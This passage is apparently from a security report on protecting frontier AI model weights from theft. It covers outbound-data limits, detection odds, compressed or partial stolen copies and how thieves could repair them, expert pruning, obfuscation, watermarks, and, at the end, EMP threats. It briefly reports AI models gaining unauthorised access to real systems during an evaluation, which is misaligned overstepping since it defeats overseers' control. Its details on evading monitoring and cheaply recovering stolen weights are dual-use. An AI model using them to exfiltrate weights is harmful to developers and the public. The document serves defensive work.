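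The limit should be physical, because malicious code with administrator rights can raise a rate limit set by a program on the server. The SL5 draft requires hardware at the enclave's boundary to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if every other control has failed. The limit applies only to outbound data, so training data can still come in at full speed.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, explains why limiting the total data that leaves a data centre works against any method of attack: if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network. A limit on the rate alone is weaker. At 1 Mbit/s, almost 4 TB can leave in a year, which is nearly two full copies of the example model, so an owner who relies on a rate limit also needs a good chance of catching the thief in time.

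### The chance of finishing unnoticed

If the owner has a probability *p* of detecting and stopping the transfer on any given day, the chance that it finishes is:

P(unnoticed) = (1 − p)ᵈᵃʸˢ

If the daily chance of detection is 1 per cent, a thief sending the full 2 TB at 1 Mbit/s has about a 16 per cent chance of finishing before being detected. The chance rises to about 89 per cent for the copy that is 16 times smaller.

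| Copy | Days at 1 Mbit/s | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB | 185 | 83% | 16% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 TB | 46 | 95% | 63% | 9% |
| 125 GB | 12 | 99% | 89% | 55% |

Brown and colleagues use 0.1 per cent in their own calculations. They call the value highly situational, and chose a low one because they expect attackers to adjust their activity to avoid notice. At that value, even a transfer lasting half a year would probably succeed, so the limit's usefulness depends on how good the monitoring is.

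The formula also assumes that the chance of detection is the same every day and doesn't depend on what happened on earlier days. Neither assumption is likely to hold. If the monitoring can't recognise a particular attack on the first day, it probably won't on the hundredth. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the monitoring can't detect the attack at all, and otherwise a 2 per cent chance of detection each day. The average chance of detection on the first day is still 1 per cent, but the chance that the malicious code sends out the full 2 TB rises from 16 to 51 per cent.

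Detection may depend on how much data the thief sends rather than how long the theft takes. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out how greater activity affects detection. If every gigabyte carries the same risk of discovery, halving the rate doubles the days needed but halves the daily risk, so the thief's overall chance of being caught stays the same. A lower limit then helps only if something else interrupts the theft in the extra time, such as a scheduled rebuild, in which staff wipe the servers and reinstall them from signed software. With a rebuild every 30 days, code that doesn't survive it can send at most 324 GB at 1 Mbit/s before the attacker has to break in again. That is about a sixth of the full model but more than twice the 125 GB copy.

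An owner can also calculate the limit from the delay they want. For a transfer to take two years, by which time rivals may well have caught up, the limit would have to be about 0.25 Mbit/s for the 2 TB file and 0.016 Mbit/s for the 125 GB copy. The second figure is safer to plan with because the thief chooses which copy to send. The SL5 draft's missing figure matters so much because a limit that looks strict for the full file could be far too loose for a smaller copy.

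### When the output is large too

Brown and colleagues estimate how much data an average user might receive each day from different kinds of AI service. Dividing a 1 Mbit/s limit by those estimates gives the number of users it could serve if they spread their requests evenly through the day:

| Daily use per person | Data per person | Users at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.24 Mbit | 360,000 |
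| The same, plus one image | 12 Mbit | 7,000 |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 243 Mbit | 360 |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 9,243 Mbit | 9 |

A text service for a laboratory's own staff fits easily within these limits. Even 0.016 Mbit/s would allow ten pages a day for about 5,700 people, though AI agents that write far more than a person would use up the allowance sooner. A large public service would not fit, because text alone for the roughly 100 million daily users that Brown and colleagues assume would average 278 Mbit/s. At that rate, the full 2 TB could leave in 16 hours. If the service were spread over 100 sites with equal limits, sending 2 TB out of any one site would take 67 days, but there would be 100 copies to guard.

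If the owner checks a service's output, however, an attacker can't use all of it. One check requires every outgoing message to match an incoming request, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls a one-in-one-out policy. Malicious code then can't start a transfer by itself, and the owner can investigate the accounts that made the requests. Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker could use at most one part in 5,000 of the output with such barriers in place. On their figures, sending out the example model would take about nine years through the text service, but only about two hours if every user also received the images, voice and video. The contrast between text and video would remain even if the assumed share were several times larger or smaller.

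Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model from the servers that produce other media. The language model sends a short text instruction across a slow link, and a separate image or voice model outside the protected area turns it into a large file. This protects the language model's weights but leaves the media models with a much looser limit on outgoing data. It also won't work if a single model produces both the text and the video.

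Text can also be compressed, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that it generally compresses better than weights do, so an owner can tighten the limit without cutting users off. The paper also sketches a system in which the most capable model only answers tightly limited questions from a weaker one, which writes the full reply. Thiergart and colleagues propose similar ways to reduce output for internal use. The enclave could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, send out summaries instead of raw results, or pass a research plan to less capable models outside. They accept that the limit relies on weights being much larger than the necessary output, and say that an owner needs other controls if they aren't.

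### Links without a limit

The calculation uses the whole facility's outbound capacity. Ten links limited to 1 Mbit/s each can send 10 Mbit/s together, which reduces the 185 days to 19. One forgotten 1 Gbit/s link reduces them to less than five hours. The owner needs to find every connection that leaves the protected area, including those for backups, logs, remote maintenance and equipment suppliers.

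Recent incidents show how easily an owner can wrongly believe that a system is cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a third party's misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. These cases are not evidence that weights were stolen or that Anthropic's bandwidth limits failed. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic also warned that its own test environments may sometimes have configuration errors that would let a capable attacker escape.

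Cloud partners add connections that the developer doesn't control. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post, argues that weights are at most as secure as the companies that supply the computing. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic says partners must have equivalent controls, but its list of examples doesn't include bandwidth limits. In a cloud, someone could also copy weights to another customer's storage without using the developer's internet connection. Anthropic says it has technical controls to prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. A developer that rents machines needs this kind of control as well as a bandwidth limit at the edge of the network.

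Limiting outgoing data also does not protect small secrets. RAND notes that research insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, and an encryption key would get through a 1 Mbit/s link almost instantly. The key should therefore stay on separate hardware that never releases it to ordinary server software.

### The cost to training across several sites

Developers may want to train one model in several data centres at once because no single site has enough power or accelerators. The sites then have to exchange updates to the weights. Unless it is compressed, a full update is about as large as the weights, so any link that can carry frequent updates can also carry a stolen copy. For a 2 TB model, sending one full update a day takes a steady 185 Mbit/s, which is enough for a thief to copy the whole model in a day.

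The SL5 draft puts security first in this conflict and requires large transfers between enclaves to be carried on encrypted drives. It lists as an open question whether training across sites can work under this rule, perhaps with substantially different methods.

There is little evidence of how much the different methods would reduce efficiency. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates that tight limits on the links between groups of GPUs would make training at least 350 times less efficient, and probably 1,000 times or more with adaptations of standard centralised methods. Lucid Computing is a vendor describing its own design, which is meant to stop people from training models on machines supplied for running them. The SL5 draft limits only traffic that leaves an enclave, so a laboratory with one large site could train there at full speed. The 350-fold figure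 is therefore a poor estimate of how much SL5 would reduce training efficiency, though it suggests that developers can't simply accept a slower link.

A developer can avoid the problem by putting the whole training run in one building, but this gives a saboteur a single target.

### What laboratories say they do

Among the large developers, Anthropic has made the clearest public statement about limiting outbound traffic. When it announced its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it said it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place around the systems that hold its weights. It called these controls more unusual than its others, and described them in its full report as experimental. It aimed to lower the limits over time until even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. Anthropic also said that to do this work it had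 to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. It thought it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

The Mythos Preview risk report still lists the controls and says they make large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable", which is a more modest claim than the original aim. Anthropic has not published the rate or the share of its links that the limits cover, so outsiders can't put its figures into the formulas above. As in 2025, Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers.

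OpenAI says it relies on "egress controls" along with access controls, hardened infrastructure and monitoring. The phrase could mean a limit on how fast data can leave, a list of permitted destinations, or both. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI described restricted network access, stronger encryption of weights and additional monitoring for its Astra model. Restricting which systems a server can contact is valuable, but it doesn't limit how much data the server can send to a permitted one.

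### Signs of a transfer

A server that only answers requests should behave predictably, which makes unusual activity easier to spot. Brown and colleagues caution that its workload still varies a lot from hour to hour, and that this variation could hide an attack. No single sign is reliable, so the owner should compare several:

| Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Outbound traffic stays near the limit, including at quiet times | A large job or a faulty log system |
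| A server sends messages that match no request | Software updates or health checks |
| A machine makes regular small contacts with an unfamiliar address | A new monitoring tool |
| A program reads the whole weight file while the model is already running | A restart or a backup |
| Processors or memory are busy with work that no job explains | A failed job that is still running |
| A management controller contacts anything outside its own network | A supplier's automatic support service |
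| Someone opens a decoy file or account | A curious employee |

The first sign is the easiest to act on because the equipment that enforces the limit can also count the traffic. That count should go to a system the servers can't alter, or malicious code on the servers could change the count.

The owner also has to authorise someone to cut the connection. At 1 Mbit/s, each day of delay lets another 10.8 GB out. That is about half a per cent of the 2 TB file but almost 9 per cent of the 125 GB copy. If the on-call engineer needs a director's approval to interrupt a service that customers pay for, the owner should count the wait as part of the response time.

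### Testing the limit with dummy data

NIST's general control on preventing exfiltration, which the SL5 draft adopts, calls for regular tests but leaves the frequency to the organisation. A safe test uses a file of random numbers that contains no weights, customer data or secrets. Random numbers work well because network equipment can't compress them and make the link look slower than it is. An authorised tester sends the file from inside the protected area to a company-owned machine outside it.

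A 1 GB file is large enough to test the limit. At 1 Mbit/s it should take about two hours and 13 minutes to send, so if it arrives in eight seconds, the link is running at 1 Gbit/s and has no effective limit. The tester should try each link in turn and then all of them together, because a thief could use them all at once. These links should include the management network, backup links and connections at cloud partners. The tester should also restart the equipment that enforces the limit or cut its power. The link should stop carrying traffic until the limit is working again.

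Such tests need repeating after every change to the network, and software can do much of the testing. Anthropic says that, where appropriate, it automatically checks new infrastructure code, for example to confirm that machines that shouldn't be able to exchange traffic can't. Automatic checks would also work for a rate limit.

Measuring the chance of detection takes longer. The testers send dummy data at a low, steady rate for ten days without telling the monitoring staff, and record whether anyone stops it. If staff stop three of 30 drills, the daily chance of detection is about 1 per cent. That figure is rough because it comes from only 30 drills, and the true chance is probably lower because real attackers will try harder than the testers to avoid notice. It is still a better basis for setting the limit than the invented 1 per cent in the table.

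## Judging what a partial or degraded copy is worth

To set a limit on outbound data, the owner has to estimate the smallest copy worth stealing. A thief who can't move all 2 TB of the example model might take a degraded copy, which holds every weight at reduced precision. If someone cuts the connection halfway through a theft, the thief is left with a partial copy, which holds exact values for only some of the weights.

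Researchers have tested degraded copies thoroughly because companies compress models to run them more cheaply, and a thief can use the same methods. Research on partial copies comes mostly from engineers who had the whole model and chose carefully which parts to remove, but a thief may not be able to choose which parts are missing.

The value of any incomplete copy also depends on how it compares with models that the thief could download for free. If a damaged frontier model performs no better than an openly published one, it is worth little except for what it reveals about how the developer built it.

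### Why weights tolerate damage

A file of 16-bit weights has much more room than the model's knowledge needs. *Linger and Lose* (2026), a study of training at low precision, trains small models on biographies of invented people and measures in bits how much they retain. It treats 2.25 bits of facts per parameter as more than a model can store, which is about a seventh of the size of a 16-bit weight. The figure is only a rough guide, because the models had at most 50 million parameters and a real model learns skills as well as facts. It suggests that most of the bits can be removed without losing the facts, but that removing more will eventually lose facts too.

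Small rounding errors in the weights also partly cancel out, because each number that a layer produces is a sum of many products. Some developers rely on this and use low-precision weights from the start. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) ran its tests in the standard 4-bit format of GPT-OSS, a pair of models that OpenAI published openly. If a developer serves its model at 4 bits, a 4-bit copy isn't degraded.

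Further training can also repair damage. Rounded weights are a much better starting point than random numbers, so a short period of ordinary training recovers much of what the rounding lost. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two small Llama models (Meta's openly published family) were nearly unusable after existing methods reduced them to about 1 bit per weight, but a method that included training kept their performance relatively strong. A thief has more freedom than a company that compresses a model to make it run quickly, because the thief can restore the copy to full size and take as long as necessary to repair it.

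### Which abilities go first

Quantisation means storing weights in fewer bits. According to *Enhancing Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models Through Saliency-Aware Partial Retraining* (2025), existing methods nearly preserve full performance at 4 bits, but 3 bits and below remain difficult. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, when it is quantised without repair. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that the model has to work through in writing.

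| Bits per parameter | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63.4% | 56.8% |
| 4 | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 1.0% |

At 3 bits, the model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing on MMLU but lost more than four fifths of its maths score. *BPDQ* (2026), which compares quantisation methods, also reports larger losses in maths than on MMLU for another 8-billion-parameter model, Ministral3-8B. At 3.3 bits, its score fell from 73.0 to 70.1 per cent on MMLU, from 85.9 to 76.8 on GSM8K, and from 54.0 to 38.8 on harder competition problems.

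How much a copy's poor performance protects the owner depends on what the thief wants. A rival who wants a model to write software or do research would be disappointed by a copy that fails at long calculations. Someone looking for dangerous knowledge might find the same copy nearly as useful as the original, so a poor maths score should not do much to reassure an owner who fears misuse. This is an inference, because the tests measured general knowledge rather than dangerous knowledge specifically.

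The number of bits per weight doesn't determine what a copy is worth, because compression methods differ and keep improving. In *Differentiable Bit-Widths*, Kang and Ryu (2026) reduced an early 7-billion-parameter Llama model to 1.61 bits per weight, and its average score on eight tests of common sense and reading fell from 63.1 to 49.0. With an older method, the model averaged only 31.0, even at 2 bits per weight. An owner who had assumed that any copy below 2 bits was worthless would have been wrong within a few years.

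Larger models may lose less performance when compressed. In Kang and Ryu's tests at 1.61 bits, first-generation Llama models kept 78 per cent of their average score at 7 billion parameters, 81 per cent at 13 billion and 85 per cent at 30 billion. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model kept only 67 per cent, possibly because Meta trained Llama 3 on far more text, which may have left less spare capacity in its weights. Large models can also degrade badly. *D²Quant* (2026) lists two 70-billion-parameter Llama models that scored 24.8 and 30.2 per cent on MMLU after an existing method reduced them to 2 bits. Frontier models are larger than any of these, which may reduce the loss, but they are also more heavily trained, which may increase it.

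Papers disagree about how well models perform at 1 bit per weight or less. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance followed a steady trend from 16 bits down to 2, then dropped abruptly at 1. *HBLLM* (2025) reports 1-bit copies that kept 74 to 89 per cent of their accuracy at answering questions. *BTC-LLM* (2025) reports that a 30-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 64.5 on a set of tests at 0.8 bits, compared with 64.4 at full precision. The last two papers each tested a method they introduced. Tests of this kind usually let the model pick from a list of answers, which hides some of the damage.

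A multiple-choice score can make a degraded copy look more useful than it is. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Benchmark Illusion*. They set half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model to zero, then asked it the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from. Of the Swahili questions that the original model had answered correctly both ways, the damaged model got 39 per cent right with the list but wrong without it. In English the figure was 12 per cent.

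In the same experiment, the model could still produce many of the answers it seemed to have lost. The share of questions it got right on its first attempt fell from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent, but the share it got right at least once in ten attempts fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent. Showing the model one worked example also closed most of the gap in several languages. A thief who tries each question several times might lose much less than the first answers suggest, at least where a correct answer is easy to recognise. An owner who wants to know what a degraded copy can do should test it with open questions, several attempts and an example or two.

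### Copies that a thief repairs

Brown and colleagues asked how small a copy could be if the thief was willing to repair it. They compressed two openly published models from Alibaba, restored them to full size and retrained them on public text. They used a billion tokens to retrain the smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, and only 50 million for the larger, Qwen2-7B. The last column gives the scores of AQLM, a leading compression method designed for running models efficiently.

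| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU after repair | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | – |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| | Random weights, same retraining | 25.6 | – |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | – |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |
| | Random weights, same retraining | 27.4 | – |

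In the rows for random weights, a model that started from random numbers and received the same retraining did little better than guessing. The retraining therefore didn't supply the knowledge, which must have survived in the compressed weights, even at about half a bit each.

The repair was also cheap. It took a billion tokens, about a seven-thousandth of the 7 trillion on which Alibaba trained the original. If the same share were enough for a model that cost $100 million to train, the repair would cost about $14,000 in computing. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model, but repair would have to cost thousands of times more to deter a thief.

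Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression with no loss of downstream performance, which slightly overstates both the compression and the quality of the copy. Sixteen divided by 1.15 is about 14, so the example model would take up 144 GB, not the 125 GB that 16-fold compression would give. The ratio also assumes that the owner stores the model at 16 bits. If the owner stores it at 4 bits, the copy is only about 3.5 times smaller. The repaired model's MMLU score hardly changed, but it was worse at predicting ordinary text. On average, it assigned the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did, and about 63 per cent less when compressed to 0.58 bits.

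The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are less alarming. At about 1.5 bits it scored 48.5, which is below the intact 1.5-billion-parameter model that a thief could download for free. But the larger model received only a twentieth of the retraining, and more retraining might have narrowed the gap. At the two higher levels, the new method had almost no advantage over AQLM.

Both models are much smaller than a frontier model, and the tests covered only multiple-choice knowledge and text prediction. Brown and colleagues did not report scores for maths or programming, the abilities that fail first in other studies. Their experiment is good evidence that a thief can steal a small model's knowledge in about 1 bit per parameter, but much weaker evidence about whether a frontier model compressed that much could still write a large program.

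Brown and colleagues report a possible 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, to 0.1 bits per parameter. At that ratio, the example model would take up 12.5 GB. The figure is based only on the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. They say they lacked the resources to evaluate the compressed model fully, and they did not test what it could do.

Information theory gives a reason to doubt it. If weights followed a bell curve and had no relation to one another, the smallest possible error after storing each in *b* bits would be:

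Remaining error = 2⁻²ᵇ

A compressed copy's squared error can be measured as a share of the error from replacing every weight with the average. That share is 0.4 per cent at 4 bits per weight, 20 per cent at 1.15 bits and 87 per cent at 0.1 bits. Real weights are related to one another, so a good method can do better, but it would have to do far better for a 0.1-bit copy to resemble the original. A low absolute squared error can also mislead, because weights tend to be smaller in larger models. If every weight is close to zero, even a copy made entirely of zeros has a small squared error.

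The paper's tests on small models don't establish where performance breaks down. For a model with 70 million parameters, the sharp bend in the curve is at about 0.1 bits per parameter according to the text, but at 0.5 to 0.6 according to the chart's caption. Until someone publishes capability tests at 0.1 bits, an owner could reasonably plan for useful copies of around 1 bit per parameter and treat anything much smaller as unproven. A cautious owner might plan for half that, since the smaller model still scored 48.4 at 0.58 bits.

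### Fragments with missing layers

Each layer of a language model uses the results of the one before. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then retrained what was left. One Llama model regained about 90 per cent of its original performance on tests where it chose from supplied answers, but only 63 per cent on tests where it had to write a solution, a program or a summary. Most of the other models also stayed below 65 per cent of their original performance on written answers.

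They then made the repair easier by retraining the models on the same kind of maths problem as in the test. Llama's score rose from 0.9 per cent after the removal to 51.5, compared with 79.3 when intact, and Qwen's rose from 2.1 to 65.2, compared with 89.4. Mistral reached only 11.3, compared with 46.1 when intact.

The models had lost basic skills. One correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens each laying six eggs a day, but then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364 instead of 192. In programs, the damaged models often left brackets unmatched or used undefined variables. Small mistakes like these ruin a long calculation or program, even if the model still interprets the question correctly.

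More training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a published Llama model with half its layers removed, which its developers had retrained on about 94 billion tokens. It kept 49 per cent of the original's score on school maths and 34 per cent on a programming test. The researchers treat this result as only suggestive, because the developers removed a larger share of the layers than the researchers did, chose them differently, and used other training data and methods. The developers also reported better results after several further stages of training, which a well-funded thief might also manage.

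Shrestha and colleagues retrained each damaged model on answers written by the intact one. This worked much better than ordinary training data, by about 26 percentage points for Llama on tests with supplied answers. A thief with only a fragment has no intact model to query unless the owner offers it as a public service. After a partial theft, the owner of a public model should therefore watch for accounts that collect answers in bulk. The owner of a model used only inside the laboratory has less to worry about.

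### Fragments with missing experts

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains several blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Most of the weights are in the experts, many of which are rarely used in any one task.

In *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how many experts a model can do without. They used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts in each layer, and did not retrain it. The table gives the model's average score over eight tests in fields including maths, programming, medicine and finance.

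| Experts kept in each layer | Chosen at random | Chosen for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (all) | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| 128 | 17.4 | 66.6 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 45.2 |

The model performed almost as well with a well-chosen half of its experts as with all of them, but much worse with a random half. Calculation again declined more than knowledge. With a random half, the model's score on a maths competition fell from 77.1 to 8.3, while its score on a medical licensing exam fell from 92.7 to 57.7.

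Other studies found a similar gap on different models. In one test in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), the full model scored 98, the best selection of experts about 97, and a random selection of the same size 27. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) removed individual neurons inside the experts. Removing a random quarter of the neurons cut a Qwen3 model's programming and maths scores to 0.6 per cent or less, while removing a chosen quarter left the scores between 81 and 95 per cent.

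Even a carefully chosen half of the experts can lose abilities outside the field it was chosen for. When Dong and colleagues selected the experts for maths, DeepSeek-R1 kept its full maths score, but its programming score fell from 63.3 to 46.1 and its score on operating a computer from 40.5 to 3.5. A half chosen for several fields averaged 61.5. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, removed half the experts from two newer open models without any detectable loss on the main programming test, and found that nearly all the damage fell on other abilities. The best way of choosing experts differed between the two models, and the method that worked best on one did significantly worse on the other. A thief therefore can't rely on a method that worked on a published model and has to test the choice on the stolen one. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts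 Pruning* also found that about half the experts could be removed before performance fell below that of the full model, and that it dropped more steeply after that.

### Whether half the storage shards would do

Storage systems usually split a large weight file into shards. The example model would fill 400 shards of 5 GB each. Nobody appears to have published a test of what a random half of a model's shards is worth, but it should be worth less than the random half of the experts that Dong and colleagues tested. Their model kept its router and everything else outside the experts, whereas a random half of the shards would probably leave gaps in those parts too.

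Some parts of a model are also indispensable. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identified a few experts whose removal cut DeepSeek-R1's average score from 75.6 to 1.8. Removing the same number at random left it at 75.5. If a model has *k* indispensable parts in separate shards, and a thief gets a random share *f* of a large number of shards, the chance of getting all the indispensable parts is about:

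P(all indispensable parts) = fᵏ

| Share of shards stolen | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 75% | 24% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |

An interrupted theft will rarely leave the thief with a random selection of the weights, because software usually copies files in order. If the shards follow the order of the layers, the thief gets all of the early layers and none of the later ones. That is probably worse for the thief than having the half-depth Llama model, because its developers chose to remove the layers whose loss would do the least damage.

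Brown and colleagues assume that a partial theft is far less valuable than a full one. This holds well for a theft that stops at an arbitrary point, but not for a mixture-of-experts model if the thief can choose what to take, because half the experts may do nearly everything the thief wants. Choosing well normally requires running the full model on examples of the task. Someone with only a stolen drive can't do that, but malicious code on a serving machine might detect which experts the model uses. Logs of which experts the model uses should therefore have the same protection as the weights.

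The table also shows why a transfer should be cut off even when it is nearly complete. A thief with three quarters of the shards may still have almost nothing usable, and the last few may be worth more than all the others together. But the thief keeps the shards already taken, so after a partial theft the owner should assume the thief will come back for the missing ones and guard those first. Shards from a checkpoint saved shortly before or after might fill some of the gaps, which makes deleting old checkpoints more urgent.

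### Measuring an actual loss

An owner who knows which files a thief took can measure how well the stolen copy works. Inside the protected area, engineers can take a copy of the model, remove everything the thief didn't get, and test what remains. To imitate a degraded copy, they can round the weights to the precision that would fit in the amount of data sent out.

The test should include some retraining, because a score taken straight after the damage can be badly misleading. Shrestha and colleagues' Llama model scored 0.9 per cent on maths at that point and would have looked worthless. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a damaged model still knows from how well it can learn a new task. A copy that has lost its general abilities might still be a good starting point for a specialised model.

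Testers also need to cover the abilities that make the model dangerous or commercially valuable, and to compare the results with those of the best openly published model. A low score on general knowledge doesn't matter to a thief who wanted help with one kind of cyberattack. Even a careful test gives only a lower bound on the copy's worth, since the thief may have more time, get better methods next year, or already hold parts from an earlier theft that nobody noticed.

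If the owner doesn't know what left, the best evidence is the amount of data. If records show that 150 GB left an enclave, that could be the whole example model at 1.15 bits per parameter, or only 7.5 per cent of it at 16 bits. The owner should prepare for the complete but degraded copy.

### Making a part useless without the whole

Ordinary encryption makes a fragment useless to anyone who lacks the key. All-or-nothing encoding is meant to protect against a thief who might also get the key. It scrambles the whole file so that nobody can recover any of it without every block. A thief with the key and 399 of the example model's 400 shards couldn't read any of the weights.

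This method suits stored backups and drives in transit, especially if the owner keeps the pieces in different places. It doesn't protect a running model, because the software has already decoded the weights. Losing one piece also makes the whole copy unusable, so the owner needs spare copies of every piece, stored where the same thief can't collect a full set.

An owner could also keep selected parts of the model in secure hardware and leave the rest outside. If the protected parts were the few indispensable experts, a thief who took everything else would have a model that scored 1.8. But *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* measured the damage without trying to repair it. Training replacements for a few missing parts might take little compute when a thief holds nearly all of the model, and an owner would have to test that before relying on the scheme.

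Most designs of this kind are for phones and laptops, where the person holding the device may be the thief. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) explains that the secure hardware in such devices has too little memory and is too slow to run a whole language model. The designs therefore disguise most of the weights and send them to the ordinary processor, while the secure hardware keeps the information needed to interpret the results. Calculating on fully encrypted weights would avoid the problem, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports slowdowns and size increases of up to 10,000 times.

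The disguises have a poor record. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports breaking one published scheme, ArrowCloak, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in another type. *LoREnc* (2026) holds back part of the weights under keys in secure hardware. It aims only to resist known methods of recovery, without the kind of proof that good encryption offers, and it doesn't cover physical eavesdropping or theft of the keys.

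A laboratory with modern accelerators has less need for such schemes, because confidential computing can protect the whole model with much less slowdown. *CloakLM* (2026), which disguises how weights are arranged in an accelerator's memory, is meant to be used alongside confidential computing. That seems the right way to use a disguise, and an owner shouldn't reduce any other protection because of it.

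### Changing the weights to hinder a thief

Brown and colleagues tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. After 100 million tokens of extra training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took up 3 to 10 per cent more space when compressed with the same error. The results were noisy, and the comparison again measured error in the weights, not the model's abilities. At best, this would enlarge a 144 GB copy to about 158 GB. Lowering the limit on outbound data by a tenth would delay a thief at least as long without changing the model.

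They also tested an idea that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023. The owner periodically transforms the weights in a way that changes the individual numbers but leaves the model's answers unchanged. A thief who copies the weights slowly then ends up with pieces from different versions that don't fit together.

Brown and colleagues found a serious weakness in their own defence. A thief can calculate a standard form of the weights that is largely the same before and after the transformation, then use a little training to make the pieces work again. They did this on one layer with little compute. Relearning all the layers at once was much harder, and they didn't demonstrate the layer-by-layer method on a complete model. Adding noise to the weights made the calculation nearly 50 per cent less accurate and lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 per cent, but they expect that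 a sophisticated attacker could filter out the noise.

Periodically transforming the weights might still slow a thief down and force them to use more computing. It doesn't help if the thief gets a whole copy out between two transformations, which is more likely with a small degraded copy than with the full file. An owner could use it as an inexpensive extra measure but shouldn't rely on the delay when setting a limit on outbound data.

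### Watermarks for tracing a stolen copy

A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a particular copy. If the model turns up elsewhere, the owner can use the watermark to prove where it came from and learn which copy leaked, though it can't prevent the theft. Each copy in the inventory would need its own mark.

Brown and colleagues consider hiding a message in the model the most promising of the three defences they tested. They hid a 128-bit message, enough to record a time and place, in one layer, which took a tenth of a second on one accelerator. After they retrained the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits had changed, and they could still read the whole message because it included error correction.

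That test was gentle, since the same paper used a billion tokens, more than 800 times as much retraining, to repair a compressed model. Brown and colleagues didn't check whether the mark survives compression to about 1 bit per parameter, so they haven't shown that it would identify a copy stolen by the method they warn about. They also say they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. A mark in a single layer wouldn't help identify a fragment that lacked that layer, but marking a layer takes a tenth of a second, so an owner could mark them all.

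To read this kind of watermark, the owner needs to see the stolen weights. That is realistic if the thief publishes or sells the file, or if police seize a server, but a state that runs the model on its own machines may never give the owner the chance. *Confidential LLM Inference* criticises watermarks and similar methods because they detect theft only afterwards and offer no exhaustive, measurable guarantee of security. Still, marking each copy costs almost nothing, and if a leaked file appears, the mark could save months of working out which partner, server or employee to investigate.

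## Protecting weights from electromagnetic pulses

An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a short burst of electromagnetic energy that can disrupt or damage electronics. In an EMP attack, the owner could lose the machines that run the model, and perhaps the drives that store its weights, without anyone entering the building, but the attacker wouldn't get a copy of the weights.

Most public warnings about EMP concern electronics and the power grid, and very little research covers what happens to data on a drive.

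### Nuclear pulses, lightning and deliberate interference

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse in three parts, called E1, E2 and E3. Criminals and others without nuclear weapons can cause intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI) by aiming strong radio energy at a target. The table draws mainly on *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), from the National Coordinating Center for Communications, an office of the US Department of Homeland Security.

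| Source | Duration | Reach | Who or what could cause it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A billionth to a millionth of a second | A region or more | A state with nuclear weapons and a way to lift them | Electronics, especially on long cables |
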